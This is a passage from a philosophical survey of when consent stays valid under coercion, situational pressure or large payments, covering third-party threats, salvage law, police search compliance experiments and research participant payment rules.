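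Gerver's *Consent and Third-Party Coercion* (2021) also looks at what the recipient owes. She holds that a victim's consent can be valid despite a third party's threat. The recipient must give the victim every option the recipient owes them, and must not add any that would reduce the victim's autonomy and that the recipient ought to withhold. Bajaj and Tomlin think this has an odd result in a variant of the pinching case, where Stranger tells Victim, "Ask me, and I promise not to do it." Stranger has now offered everything Victim is owed, so Victim's consent to the pinch seems to be valid, but only as long as Stranger doesn't pinch. Bajaj and Tomlin compare this to lending someone a car for Tuesday on condition that they don't borrow it on Tuesday. Gerver agrees that such consent would not be valid, but they can't see how her test implies this. Enoch's account seems to avoid the problem,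 because Victim still hasn't agreed to be pinched in preference to having neither a pinch nor broken glasses.

### Coercion that obtains consent and coercion that only motivates it

*Consenting Under Third-Party Coercion* (Kiener 2022) starts with an example from Joseph Millum. Coercer threatens to beat Victim up unless she gets a tattoo from Recipient's parlour. Recipient has no particular wish to tattoo her but has no other way to stop Coercer, and Victim asks him to go ahead. It seems permissible for him to tattoo her. But tattooing someone requires their valid consent, and if coercion always invalidates consent, she hasn't given it.

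In *Consent Under Pressure*, Millum (2013) accepts that Victim's consent is invalid. He thinks Recipient may go ahead anyway if the tattoo is a reasonable joint decision, in which each takes the other's viewpoint as seriously as their own. Kiener replies that such a decision has all the essential features of valid consent, so he sees little reason to call it anything else. He also doubts that the decision has to be joint. Suppose someone will kill Recipient if he does the tattoo, and Victim manipulates him into doing it. She has hardly taken his viewpoint seriously, but he does not wrong her by giving her the tattoo.

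Kiener instead gives up the rule that coercion always invalidates consent. He thinks it does so only if the recipient obtains the consent by coercion, and not if coercion merely motivates the victim to give it. A recipient obtains consent by coercion if they:

1. exert the coercion or collaborate with the person who does;
2. exploit it by demanding something extra that the coercer had not demanded;
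3. facilitate its success by denying the victim another way to escape the threat, when providing one would not impose unreasonable costs on anyone.

Bystander does none of these things. Stranger would do the third by pinching Victim, because leaving Victim alone costs nothing.

Kiener argues that his test handles some cases better than Dougherty's. In one case, *No Hero*, Recipient can save Victim from Coercer by giving her either of two tattoos. Recipient would suffer severe physical harm if he gave her the smaller, less painful one, so he offers only the other, and Victim consents to it. If she could control his actions, she would choose the smaller tattoo, so he isn't acting as an extension of her agency. Kiener thinks her consent is still valid, because nobody can expect Recipient to make that sacrifice.

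Dougherty could reply that Victim's request takes Recipient's unwillingness as given. But then he would have to explain why a victim's request to Bully doesn't also take Bully's unwillingness to back down as given. The natural answer is that Bully owes it to Victim to withdraw the threat, while Recipient doesn't owe it to anyone to endure that much pain. That answer would bring Dougherty's view close to Enoch's.

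Kiener's own hardest case is *Envelope*. Recipient gets a letter containing a stranger's online banking password and an invitation to log on, along with a video of the stranger writing the letter at gunpoint. Recipient knows the stranger has escaped but has no way to contact them. Logging on would clearly be wrong, yet Recipient hasn't mistreated the stranger in any way that could explain why the consent is invalid.

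Kiener answers that by logging on, Recipient would make the coercion succeed, and that this success would invalidate the consent. Both happen at the same moment, but the first explains the second, just as King Midas's food becomes inedible because it turns to gold. Kiener concedes that on this view the stranger's consent is valid, or neither valid nor invalid, until Recipient logs on. Readers who dislike this can say instead that coerced consent starts out invalid and becomes valid if the recipient behaves properly.

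Enoch thinks Kiener gets the cases right but doesn't explain them. In Enoch's view, saying that consent is valid towards one person and invalid towards another only restates the puzzle, and the lack of explanation is especially clear when a recipient's later action decides whether earlier consent was valid. This seems a fair criticism of what Kiener says about *Envelope*. It is less damaging when the recipient's misconduct comes before the consent, as when a tattooist raises his prices for a frightened customer.

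### Partly valid consent

Bajaj and Tomlin deny that anyone can give fully valid consent under severe coercion. In one of their examples, X will kill Y unless she has sex with Z. In another, X will kill Y unless she consents to sex with Z, and her consent alone is enough to save her. In both cases, Z knows about the threat and Y agrees. Like Gerver and Dougherty, Bajaj and Tomlin think Z may go ahead only if the sex itself is needed to save Y's life and she consents to it. But they think it would be mistaken and insulting to call the sex fully consensual.

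Their explanation is that coerced consent weakens Z's duty without removing it. Suppose the duty not to have sex with Y without her consent has a weight of 100, her coerced consent reduces this to 40, and the reason to save her life has a weight of 70. Z may not have sex with Y if she doesn't consent, because 70 does not outweigh 100, but may if she gives coerced consent, because 70 outweighs 40. If giving consent is enough by itself to save her life, Z has no comparable reason to outweigh the remaining 40, so Z may not have sex with her.

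Kiener had considered the idea that the tattooist wrongs Victim but chooses the lesser evil. He objected that this would allow the tattooist to tattoo her against her will whenever the beating would be worse. Bajaj and Tomlin's version avoids this, because the duty keeps its full weight if she refuses. Kiener's other objection, that Victim has no grounds to resent the tattooist or demand an apology, is harder to answer. Bajaj and Tomlin think that Z should regret having wronged Y and perhaps feel remorse, though he did the right thing. They compare him to a friend who promises you not to worry your parents while you are travelling, but tells them when you are in danger because they could help. The friend acts permissibly and for your sake but still breaks a promise to you.

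A further problem is that smashing the teapot to save the vase does no good if Victim cares about them equally. Bajaj and Tomlin reply that if Victim asks for the teapot to be smashed, the request is itself a reason to do it, because it leaves Victim some control. If Victim says only "Smash it if you want, I don't care", they think Bystander should leave it alone, though they admit intuitions will vary.

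They also concede that Y cannot release Z completely, even if she wants to. But their view lets her say that she gave permission and was still wronged, and she may want that recognized. This is an advantage in the sexual cases, but it is of little use to the refugee. If the account applies to him, the aid worker wrongs him slightly by driving him to safety at his request, which is hard to believe. Enoch suggests that consent may not be the only thing that makes sex permissible. If so, the feeling that something is wrong between Y and Z may not show that her consent is defective.

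The four accounts mostly agree about who may do what. They disagree more about a recipient who knows nothing of the threat.

| Case | Dougherty | Enoch | Kiener | Bajaj and Tomlin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teapot | Valid | Valid | Valid | Partly valid, and Bystander may smash it |
| Pinch, when Stranger knows of the threat | Invalid | Invalid | Invalid | At most partly valid, and Stranger may not pinch |
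| Pinch, when Stranger could not have known | Invalid | Valid | Probably valid | At most partly valid, so Stranger wrongs Victim unknowingly |
| *No Hero* | Invalid, if Kiener reads him correctly | Valid, if Recipient owes no more | Valid | Partly valid, and Recipient may go ahead |

### A recipient who knows, profits or helped

A recipient who arranged the threat is in much the same position as someone who made it. If the bodyguard is working with Badguy, Enoch thinks Goodguy's right to keep his money and stay unharmed holds against both of them, so the bodyguard has no claim to his fee. A bodyguard who merely makes no effort to stop Badguy, because threats are good for business, is a borderline case, and Enoch suggests treating the validity of the consent as a matter of degree.

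Profiting from a threat does not by itself invalidate consent. People under threat can validly agree to pay a bodyguard, for example. Kiener distinguishes getting an advantage from taking advantage. The tattooist may charge Victim his normal price. If he charges five times as much because he knows she would do anything to escape, her consent to the price is invalid, but her consent to the tattoo is still valid, so he wrongs her over the money without violating her rights over her body. Wertheimer drew a similar distinction for a stranded driver who agrees to pay $200 for a tow. The driver's permission to move the car may be valid even if the promise to pay the full amount isn't binding.

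The recipient's knowledge of the threat is not enough to invalidate consent either, since the aid worker, the bodyguard and the tattooist all know about it. Knowledge matters because it can change what the recipient owes the victim. A bystander who knows that Badguy has ordered Goodguy to pay them can accept the money, keep it safe until the danger has passed and give it back. Enoch thinks the bystander owes Goodguy this, provided it isn't burdensome, and so has no right to keep the money. Kiener imagines that Coercer is a great fan of the tattooist and would withdraw the threat if the tattooist telephoned. If the tattooist refuses to call and then does the tattoo, Victim's consent is invalid.

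According to Kiener, Gerver goes further and holds that a recipient who knows of the threat and fails to obtain valid consent is also implicitly threatening to let the victim face the harm unless the victim does as they say. This is a fairly good description of the tattooist who won't pick up the telephone, but not of *Envelope*, where Recipient never communicates with the victim.

Sometimes the person who receives consent doesn't know about a threat but should. The philosopher David Owens holds that a threat can invalidate a promise only if the person receiving the promise made the threat or already knew of it, and he thinks the same is true of consent. Kiener offers a counterexample in which a woman's uncle coerces her into donating a kidney to her cousin. Hospital policy would let the surgeon declare her incompatible and keep the reason private, but he misses signs he should have noticed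 and never sees her without her uncle. Kiener thinks her consent is invalid because the surgeon deprived her of an easy escape.

This is persuasive about surgeons, who have special duties to their patients. It is less clear how much a tattooist must do to find out whether a client's uncle is threatening them. Kiener deliberately leaves open what counts as an unreasonable cost, and many real cases will depend on it.

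### Pressure from a whole society

In the cases so far, someone made a threat, but Gerver's book also covers pressure that millions of people exert together. Stigma against the unmarried puts pressure on single people to marry, and voters put pressure on migrants to return to their countries of origin by supporting candidates who round them up, even if no individual tells them to marry or leave. Victor Tadros, a philosopher of law, discusses an older example in a conversation from University of Oxford Podcasts (2026). People expected wives to consent to sex with their husbands, so marriage was a way of pressuring women into sex.

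The Complaint Principle doesn't obviously apply here, because no one person imposes the penalty and avoiding it may not be the only reason for consenting. A single woman may marry both because she is tired of her relatives' pity and because she loves the man. Dougherty leaves the question of such structural constraints open. He suggests asking which parts of the social environment a person has to accept when giving consent, and which they can still legitimately complain about.

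Enoch's account is easier to extend, because it already allows consent to be valid in a situation that wrongs the person consenting. He describes a woman in a patriarchal, polygamous community who agrees to become a man's third wife. She consents to this rather than to the other lives open to her there, which may be very bad, but not rather than to life in a more equal society. Her consent therefore doesn't show that her options were just. What it permits the man to do depends on what he owes her. The more he collaborates with the system, the more he owes it to her to improve it, and the less he can rely on her consent. Enoch says much the same about people who buy goods made in sweatshops.

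We can also apply Gerver's 2021 test to the migrants. Suppose they have a right to stay but agree to leave because they fear being rounded up. An immigration official who has a duty to let them stay, but offers only a flight or detention, does not obtain valid consent to put them on the plane. A charity that has no say over policy and pays for the flight at their request may well obtain it. The official, who is backed by the electorate, resembles the soldier, and the charity resembles the aid worker.

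Almost everyone contributes a little to the pressure. A groom who has occasionally joked about spinsters has helped to sustain the stigma that pushed his bride towards marriage, but his share is tiny. If his share decides how far he can rely on her consent, her consent will be almost fully valid even if the pressure on her was overwhelming. Extending partial validity to stigma has the opposite problem. If strong social pressure worked like severe coercion, a husband might wrong his wife just because others had pitied her for being single. Bajaj and Tomlin don't extend partial validity this way, and their account is more plausible as a result.

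Social pressure can also change what people want, which a single threat usually doesn't. Goodguy preferred paying to being beaten long before he met Badguy, and the threat only made that preference relevant. By contrast, a society that keeps people badly informed may lead someone to believe that an unproductive life has no value, and to consent to surgery because of that belief. Blog of the APA's *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026) treats such consent as less than fully effective, but holds that some preferences formed under unjust pressure can support effective consent. Its example is Holt, who has never wanted children. Holt's society punishes childless people with stigma and material penalties, and Holt's partner adds to the pressure. The partner has a weaker case than the groom for treating all this as mere background.

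## Pressure from circumstances and from the setting of a request

The stigma against Holt comes from other people, but a storm or an illness can leave someone with just as little choice, even if nobody has mistreated them. A polite request can also be very hard to turn down. Situational pressure is pressure to agree that comes from a person's circumstances or from the setting of a request, not from a threat. According to Kiener, almost all theorists assume that only people, not circumstances, can coerce. But a choice might be involuntary even if nobody coerced it.

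### Having no acceptable alternative

The political philosopher Serena Olsaretti thinks that a choice is non-voluntary if and only if someone makes it because they believe their alternatives are unacceptable. Bornschein (2022) explains in *Should Libertarians Reject the Free Market?* that Olsaretti treats acceptability as objective. On her view, going without food, water or shelter is unacceptable, whatever the person thinks. But someone who regards champagne as the only tolerable drink at a party still chooses it voluntarily.

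*The Concept of Voluntariness* (Colburn, 2008) retells two examples that Olsaretti uses to distinguish voluntariness from freedom. Daisy lives in a city surrounded by desert. She is free to leave, since nobody would stop her, but she stays non-voluntarily, because she would die on the way. Wendy lives in a city surrounded by a fence she cannot get through. She isn't free to leave, but she stays voluntarily, because she likes the city and would stay anyway.

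Whether a choice is voluntary depends on why the person makes it, so one person may choose voluntarily while another with the same options does not. Someone who takes a job knowing that the alternative is starvation takes it voluntarily if they would have wanted it anyway. The person's beliefs about their options also matter, even when those beliefs are false. Colburn describes a bank manager who opens the safe because she mistakenly thinks a robber's gun is loaded. She acts non-voluntarily. A second manager mistakenly thinks the gun is empty and opens the safe because she dislikes her employers, so she acts voluntarily.

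Colburn thinks that only serious harm to the person choosing can make an alternative unacceptable in the relevant sense. Otherwise, a strong swimmer who thinks it would be unacceptable to walk past a baby drowning in a pond would save the baby non-voluntarily. In a reply also titled *The Concept of Voluntariness*, Olsaretti accepts Colburn's point about beliefs but thinks that the moral character of the options should also count.

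Joseph Raz set a more demanding standard in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He argued that an autonomous life requires suitable mental abilities, independence from coercion and manipulation, and an adequate range of options. He imagined a man trapped in a pit who has enough to eat but can decide only such things as whether to sleep now or later. He also imagined a woman on a desert island who spends all her time escaping a fierce animal. Neither has an adequate range of options, because the man's choices are all trivial and any mistake by the woman could kill her.

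Raz was describing what makes a whole life autonomous, so his requirement is hard to apply to a single act of consent. If a doctor climbed into the pit and offered to set the man's broken leg, it would be odd to say that the man could not validly agree because he had so little else to decide. Olsaretti's account is about particular choices, so it is the more natural basis for a test of consent.

### Surgery or death

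The patient with acute appendicitis agrees to an operation only because he will die without it. His consent is plainly valid, even though his choice is non-voluntary on Olsaretti's definition. If the consent were invalid, the surgeon would have to let him die or operate as if he were unconscious and unable to agree. Neither is a sensible way to treat a competent adult who has just said yes. The surgeon would also have to respect a refusal, so it would be strange to treat the patient's agreement as invalid.

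The main reply is that a choice can be involuntary without making consent invalid. Olsaretti developed her account to explain when people should bear the consequences of their choices. The patient may authorise the operation and still have a good case for not paying the whole bill, since they had no acceptable way to avoid it. Colburn considers a similar argument about the swimmer, who deserves praise for saving the baby but might ask for compensation for a ruined wristwatch. He is not persuaded, partly because he finds the distinction between two kinds of responsibility unclear. The distinction seems easier to accept in the medical case, because permission to operate is clearly separate from liability for the bill.

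However, the reply conflicts with the usual view that consent must be voluntary to be valid. "Voluntary" could have a different sense in that view, but Bernard Williams's definition, which Colburn quotes, doesn't explain why the patient's consent is valid and a robbery victim's is not. On that definition, an action is voluntary if it is intentional and, to the extent that the person deliberated, results from that deliberation. Both the patient's consent and the victim's decision to hand over a wallet are voluntary in this sense. Both are non-voluntary in Olsaretti's sense, so that sense doesn't explain the difference either.

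The patient's consent to surgery is valid, probably because the surgeon did not cause the appendicitis and is not withholding anything the patient is owed. In Enoch's terms, the patient agrees to surgery rather than death, and has no claim against the surgeon to be healthy without surgery. This explanation implies that a lack of acceptable alternatives does not invalidate consent by itself. It also suggests that the consent could be invalid if the surgeon took advantage of the emergency.

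### A price agreed in a storm

Maritime courts have long dealt with people who take advantage of emergencies. In *The Port Caledonia and The Anna* (1903), a ship in difficulty needed a tow, and the master of a tug demanded "£1,000 or no rope". The ship's master agreed, but an English court set the agreement aside and awarded the tug £200.

The ship's master had no acceptable alternative, and on Olsaretti's account would have agreed non-voluntarily even to a price of £200. But the court replaced only the price and did not treat the tow itself as something done without permission. Similarly, under the 1989 International Convention on Salvage, a court may annul or change a salvage contract if the parties made it under the influence of danger and its terms are also inequitable, or if the payment is far too large or too small for the service.

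This is a good solution because it protects the shipowner without discouraging rescues. Salvors could demand nearly the value of the ship if courts enforced every price, and a tug might not come if courts refused to enforce any price agreed in danger. A Texas court could in principle also have reduced Eugenia Demotsis's debt to a fair return on the drachmas. That would have been harder than pricing a tow, since the judges would have had to decide what a fair return was on a loan in an occupied country.

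The salvage rule seems to be about consent as well as fairness. A contract can be unfair even if everyone agreed to it freely, but courts do not usually rewrite a bad bargain between two merchants who could have gone elsewhere. People are ordinarily held to a harsh price because they could have refused it, and the danger seems to remove that reason.

### Working to avoid starvation

Olsaretti often discusses a worker who takes a hazardous, badly paid job because the alternative is starvation. She uses the case against libertarians, who hold that almost any interference with a person requires that person's voluntary consent. She argues that if poor people's choices are often non-voluntary, libertarians should support regulation and a publicly funded safety net, which would give everyone acceptable options.

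Bornschein replies that, on her account, libertarians could still object to taxation as coercive, but they would have to treat contracts as unenforceable whenever one party signed for lack of an acceptable alternative. That would include most contracts made by the very poor, even with each other. He points to research by the economists Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo, who attribute the high interest rates that moneylenders charge poor borrowers to the lack of reliable, cheap enforcement. People who could not bind themselves to repay would find it even harder to borrow.

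He adds that voiding contracts does little for Olsaretti's worker. An employee who can leave at any time has no obligation to keep working, so there is nothing to cancel. But suppose the workers form a union and negotiate better pay under a contract that obliges all of them to pay dues. If the worker still has no acceptable alternative to the job, the obligation to pay dues is non-voluntary. The revised libertarian view then implies that the union contract violates the worker's rights, while the original arrangement with lower pay did not.

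This is a strong argument against treating non-voluntary consent as invalid, but it is weaker as a defence of the worker's situation. Someone can think that the worker's consent is valid, so that the employer does not wrong the worker by accepting their labour, and also that it is unjust for anyone to have to choose between this job and hunger.

Olsaretti has also suggested a narrower view in response to an example by Gordon Barnes, in which you are lost in a desert and a traveller who knows the way lets you follow. You have no alternative, but nobody has treated you unjustly. Olsaretti agrees, but compares this with a traveller who will lead you out only if you promise to work for ten years at subsistence wages. She thinks this traveller is "intentionally and avoidably contributing" to your being forced. Bornschein doubts this, because being lost is what leaves you without an acceptable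 alternative.

Both seem partly right. The traveller did not strand you, but did demand ten years of work for the only way out. The tug master did something similar, and a court could respond in the same way, by replacing the promise with a reasonable fee. This is harder to do for wages in general. A court reduces the price of a tow after the rescue has happened, but an employer who expects to pay more may not hire, and Bornschein warns that the worker could then have neither a job nor a safety net.

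### Hale's argument about property

The legal economist Robert Hale thought coercion was everywhere in a market economy. In *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923), he argued roughly as follows. The law forbids people to take other people's food, and owners will part with it only for money. Most people can get money only by working for a business owner, on terms the owner accepts. So the state's protection of property pressures people without property to do what owners want. Hale thought the pressure was mutual, since workers can also withhold labour that employers need. He did not think calling something coercive was enough to condemn it.

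*Are Markets Coercive?*, a 2026 article in *Politics, Philosophy and Economics*, rejects both Hale's answer and the libertarian one. According to the author's summary, Hale's reasoning applies equally to rights over one's own body, since the law also stops a dying patient from taking a stranger's kidney. If excluding others from property is coercive, a person who keeps both kidneys is coercing the patient, which is absurd. A follower of Hale could accept this conclusion and say the coercion is justified. But the more things count as coercion, the less the word helps us identify arrangements that deserve criticism.

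Libertarians have the opposite problem. If voluntary exchange is non-coercive by definition, they can't use coercion to explain why a competitive market is better than a monopoly. The article therefore concedes that markets are coercive in a descriptive sense, but holds that how much this matters varies. It matters a lot in a company town, or where workers have only one possible employer, but often matters little in a competitive market with a decent safety net, where people have alternatives and can meet their vital needs.

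This seems a sensible way to compare economic systems, but it can't be used to determine whether a particular tenant's consent to a lease is valid. Hale's kind of coercion cannot invalidate consent, because if it did, nobody could validly buy a loaf of bread, and the baker's agreement to sell it would be doubtful too. Even under much greater coercion, a worker in a company town who has very few alternatives may still want the power to accept a job. Degrees of coercion could help courts decide which terms to examine closely, as the salvage courts do.

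### Prisoners and relatives

In other cases a person has the acceptable alternative of saying no but finds it very hard to do so. If a guard asks a prisoner to join a medical trial, the prisoner might be able to refuse without penalty but may still feel unable to. According to Kiener, some scholars think this feeling can itself amount to coercion.

This feeling can have two causes. If the prisoner thinks that refusing might bring worse treatment or delay parole, Dougherty's Subjective Principle implies that the consent is invalid, even if the guard has no such intention. The principle does not apply if the prisoner is only used to obeying and fears no penalty. American federal rules for research in prisons address the fear about parole. Researchers must have assurance that parole boards will ignore participation, and must tell prisoners so in advance. This could reassure a prisoner who believes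 it, but it may do little about the habit of obedience.

A person whose brother needs a kidney is under a different kind of pressure, and Kiener notes a debate about whether moral and social expectations can coerce them. The disagreement between Colburn and Olsaretti bears on this debate. If moral reasons can make an alternative unacceptable, a woman who donates only because she thinks refusing would be wrong donates non-voluntarily. Colburn's view implies that she donates voluntarily, because he holds that an act is non-voluntary only if the person does it solely to avoid serious harm. But he also counts harm to people whose well-being she treats as her own, so a woman who donates only because she can't face losing her brother may donate non-voluntarily.

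On either view, a non-voluntary donor's consent can still be valid. People who love their relatives often feel that they have no choice but to help them, and hospitals would be wrong to turn away all such donors. A sister who doesn't want to donate but dreads her family's anger is in a worse position, because her family may be penalising her refusal in a way she can legitimately complain about. She may look just like a willing donor to the surgeon, which is a reason to let every potential donor withdraw in private.

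### Asking people to hand over their phones

Almost everyone agrees to many requests even though refusing carries no obvious penalty. In *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent*, Sommers and Bohns (2019) studied one such request, which they expected people to find intrusive. They were interested in American police searches, most of which rely on the consent of the person searched. The law requires this consent to be voluntary, so judges often have to decide how free the person was to refuse.

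The first experiment had 203 undergraduate participants, randomly divided into two groups. An experimenter, also an undergraduate and in ordinary clothes, asked each member of one group to unlock their phone and hand it over. The experimenter said only that they needed to take it outside for a moment "to check for some things". Members of the other group sat in the same kind of room, read the same request and predicted what they would do.

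Of the 103 people who faced the real request, 100 handed over their phones. Only 28 per cent of the forecasters thought they would do so themselves, and 14 per cent thought a reasonable person would. The forecasters also overestimated how free people would feel to refuse. On a scale from 1 to 7, they predicted an average of 4.1 for themselves, while those who faced the request reported 3.3.

A second experiment tested the common reform proposal of telling people that they can refuse. The experimenter told some participants that they had the right to refuse and that refusing would not affect their participation or payment.

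| | Handed over the phone | Predicted that they would |
|---|---|---|
| Not told that they could refuse | 90% | 12% |
| Told that they could refuse | 83% | 30% |

Of the people who received the notice, 81 per cent were sure that they could refuse without penalty, compared with 30 per cent of those who did not. But the notice did not make those facing the request feel significantly freer, and the fall in compliance from 90 to 83 per cent was not statistically significant. The experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, because each of the groups that faced the request had only about 50 people. A study of highway stops in Ohio found no fall in consent after police had to tell drivers that they were free to go, though other things may have changed over the same period.

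Drivers seem to agree to police searches about as often as the students agreed to hand over their phones, although the settings differ. Students in a trusted university may have assumed that nothing bad could happen to their phones, while drivers may fear an armed officer. The legal scholars Oren Bar-Gill and Barry Friedman put the share of drivers who consent to a vehicle search at 85 to 90 per cent. In one six-month period in 2006, Los Angeles police asked 16,228 drivers for permission to search, and all but three agreed. When Sommers and Bohns asked 99 people online to guess the percentage who agreed, with a bonus for accuracy, the average guess was about 65 per cent. In *Consent searches and underestimation of compliance* (2024), Sommers and Bohns varied the type of search, its consequences and the people taking part, and outsiders still underestimated compliance.

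### From feeling pressured to invalid consent

High compliance does not by itself show that consent is invalid. Nearly everyone would pass the salt if asked, and nobody questions their consent. Sommers and Bohns' stronger evidence is that people who faced the request reported feeling less free than forecasters expected. In the second experiment, 17 people who handed over their phones thought a reasonable person would have refused. Sommers and Bohns conclude that most participants probably did something they would have preferred not to do. They acknowledge that their design cannot settle whether the predictions or the behaviour better reflect what people really want, and that nobody knows which score on a seven-point scale would count as coercion in law.

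Sommers and Bohns offer three possible reasons why people complied, each with different implications for the validity of their consent. Participants may have deferred to the experimenter's authority, wanted to avoid the embarrassment of implying that the experimenter was untrustworthy, or handed over the phone without really thinking. The embarrassment of refusing is minor and nobody wrongfully imposes it, so the consent would be valid on most of the accounts discussed so far. Deference to authority is more worrying if it comes from fear of what the authority might do. If people acted without thinking, they may hardly have made a decision at all, which is closer to a failure of attention than to duress.

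The argument that consent is invalid is stronger in the police case than in the laboratory case because refusing an officer may carry a real risk. Judge Julia Cooper Mack of the District of Columbia's highest court wrote in a dissent that no reasonable innocent black man who knew American history would feel free to walk away from officers searching a bus. A driver who agrees because he thinks an officer might hurt him has a much better claim that his consent is invalid than a student who agrees to avoid an awkward moment. Compliance rates can't distinguish fear from awkwardness. In Illinois in 2017, between 85 and 93 per cent of drivers in every racial group consented, but they may have had quite different reasons.

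The experiments cast the most doubt on how courts assess consent. In *United States v. Drayton* (2002), the Supreme Court asked whether a reasonable person would have understood that they were free to refuse. Judges usually answer by looking at whether officers spoke politely or drew their weapons. The experimenters were polite and unarmed, yet people in the same laboratory misjudged how others would behave by up to 83 percentage points. Sommers and Bohns did not test judges, who might do better. But a judge who thinks "I would have said no" has very weak evidence that the suspect could easily have refused.

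The legal scholar Janice Nadler has argued that courts are really deciding whether the police behaved acceptably, whatever they write about the suspect's state of mind. If so, the experiments show that the courts' stated reasons are unreliable, but not that every result is wrong. Someone who judges validity by the conduct of the person asking could accept some of these searches even if the suspect felt very little freedom, but would have to defend the officer's conduct openly, including the choice to ask a question that almost nobody refuses.

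### Forms and ready-made refusals

A written form gives people time to read and a place to say no, but it may also make them feel more pressured than a spoken request would. In 2019, Sommers and Bohns expected that people might refuse more often if they could tick a box in private. But in Sommers and Bohns (2026), *Forms of Commitment*, people who received a written request for an unrestricted search of their phones felt more pressured than those the experimenter asked aloud. In a second experiment, participants regarded written consent as more binding than spoken consent in a variety of situations. In a third, introducing written consent led people to give less weight to what someone had said aloud.

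Sommers and Bohns think that consent forms remind people of contracts. In medicine and research, people are usually allowed to change their minds after signing, but someone who sees the form as a contract may go through with a procedure they no longer want. The result does not show that signed consent is less valid than spoken consent, since people can feel more pressured and still decide freely. But it is a reason not to treat a signature as proof that the person felt able to refuse.

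Giving people words to refuse with seems more promising. Schlund, Sommers and Bohns (2024), in *Giving people the words to say no leads them to feel freer*, ran two laboratory experiments with 535 participants in total. Telling people exactly what they could say to decline made their decisions feel more voluntary than only telling them that they could decline. This fits the idea that people often comply because they can't think of a polite way out. Providing the words would probably help a student with a phone more than a prisoner who fears the guard, since knowing how to say no doesn't change what happens after a refusal.

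## Can a payment be too large for valid consent?

In January 2016, six men in a French drug trial were hospitalised, and one of them died. The trial, in Rennes, was the first to give people BIA 10-2474, a compound meant to treat anxiety, movement disorders and chronic pain. *Paying Research Participants* (Largent and Fernandez Lynch, 2017) reports that participants received €1,900, including travel expenses, for staying at the test centre for two weeks, taking the drug on ten consecutive days, undergoing extensive medical tests and giving at least 40 blood samples. According to *When money talks*, many people thought afterwards that this was too much.

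The payment was high but not extraordinary. A 2005 review of 467 American studies that paid their participants found totals from $5 to $2,000, with a median of $155. Researchers at the US National Institutes of Health later put the usual payment for a blood sample at $20, so 40 samples alone would come to $800.

The drug would have been just as dangerous, and the trial no better designed, if the company had paid €190 or €19,000. With the smaller sum, fewer people would probably have volunteered, and those who did would have taken the same risk for less. The larger sum might have attracted more people and given anyone with a disqualifying illness more reason to hide it. It might also have made some participants' consent invalid, depending on how large payments affect people's decisions.

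### What the official texts say

Research rules often warn against undue inducement, which many of them call undue influence, but their definitions differ. The Belmont Report, a 1979 statement of the principles behind American research regulations, defines it as the offer of "an excessive, unwarranted, inappropriate or improper reward or other overture" to obtain compliance. It adds that an ordinarily acceptable inducement may become undue if the person is especially vulnerable. This definition is mostly about the reward, and it is nearly circular because calling a reward improper doesn't explain what is wrong with it.

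The Common Rule, which governs most federally funded research on people in the United States, requires researchers to seek consent only in circumstances that minimise the possibility of coercion or undue influence. It defines neither term, even after a 2017 revision.

The 2016 guidelines of the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) say that compensation must not be so large that people consent "against their better judgment". They advise ethics committees to ask whether the money would lead the average person likely to enrol to do so. According to the guidelines, this is of little concern in low-risk studies, but the concern grows as the risks rise.

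CIOMS also says researchers should pay participants for time and inconvenience, but not for risk, and should base the payment on the local minimum hourly wage. People can disagree about which hours to count in a residential trial. The €1,900 for the fortnight in Rennes is about €5.65 an hour if every hour counts, and about €17 if only eight hours a day count.

| Text | Does it say that payment can coerce? | What makes an inducement undue? |
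|---|---|---|
| Belmont Report | It does not discuss payment | An excessive or improper reward |
| Common Rule | It does not discuss payment | No definition |
| Answers to common questions from the US Office for Human Research Protections | No, it mentions only undue influence | An excessive or inappropriate reward, such as a payment that could compromise someone's evaluation of the risks |
| Information sheet from the US Food and Drug Administration | Yes | No definition |
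| CIOMS guidelines | No, they warn of undue inducement | A payment large enough to make people consent against their better judgement |

More recent statements have not settled the matter. *A taxing problem* reports that a committee advising the US health secretary thinks most kinds of research payment raise no concern about undue influence. But Abadie, Anderson and colleagues (2025) complain in *Pursuing Fair and Just Compensation for Research Participants* that researchers get little guidance on which influences are undue. Peyro-Saint-Paul, Gaillard and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint in *Ethical and social recognition of participation in drug clinical trials* about European rules on when and how much to compensate participants.

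### Four worries about payment

People who object to a payment may be worried about coercion, bad judgement, lies or the recruitment of the poor. These worries are easy to confuse, and only some of them bear on whether consent is valid.

Coercion invalidates consent, but on the usual view a genuine offer of payment does not coerce, however large it is. A researcher who tells patients that they will lose health care they need unless they join a study does coerce them, whatever the study pays. In a 2012 survey that Millum and Garnett cite, however, 65 per cent of ethics committee members, researchers and others agreed that an offer of payment coerces people if they would not otherwise have taken part. By that standard, most employers coerce their staff, because most people would not do their jobs without pay.

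The timing of payment is more worrying than the amount. Suppose a participant in Rennes wanted to leave after a week, and the researchers would pay him nothing unless he stayed to the end. If he had already earned half the money, they would be threatening to withhold money they owed him, and his consent to the second week would be doubtful. It would be harder to call this a threat if he had accepted fair terms under which he earned nothing until the end. The Office for Human Research Protections recommends that longer studies pay participants in proportion to the time they take part, so that they feel able to withdraw.

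Money may invalidate someone's consent if it distorts their judgement of risk. Largent and Fernandez Lynch think this invalidates consent mainly by impairing comprehension. A participant who can think only about the money may fail to take in what the drug could do. This is different from understanding the danger and deciding that €1,900 is worth it, as people do with many jobs. Experiments have so far found little sign that higher payments make people overlook risks.

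Lying about eligibility does not by itself make a participant's consent invalid. Someone who hides an illness to get into a trial may know exactly what they are agreeing to. If anyone's consent is defective, it is probably the researchers', because they agreed to enrol and pay someone they would have turned away if they had known. The lie may still endanger the participant or spoil the results.

The worry that payment attracts mainly poor people is about fairness. A poor person can validly agree to join a trial for the money, but it may still be wrong for poor people to bear most of the risks of research that benefits everyone. Raising the payment could reduce this imbalance, because richer people are more likely to volunteer for €19,000 than for €190. Largent and Fernandez Lynch also cite a study in which patients with household incomes below $50,000 were 27 per cent less likely to take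 part in cancer trials, so not all research draws mainly poor people.

### Emanuel's argument

The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel thinks that complaints of undue inducement are almost always mistaken. On his definition, undue inducement has four elements. Someone offers a good that the other person wants, the offer is excessive or irresistible, it causes bad judgement, and the bad judgement leads the person to run a substantial risk of serious harm. All four are necessary. He argues in *Ending Concerns about Undue Inducement* (2004) that an otherwise ethical trial cannot meet this definition. With the details that Largent and Fernandez Lynch supply, the argument runs:

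1. A payment unduly induces someone only if it leads them, through bad judgement, to take an unreasonable risk of serious harm.
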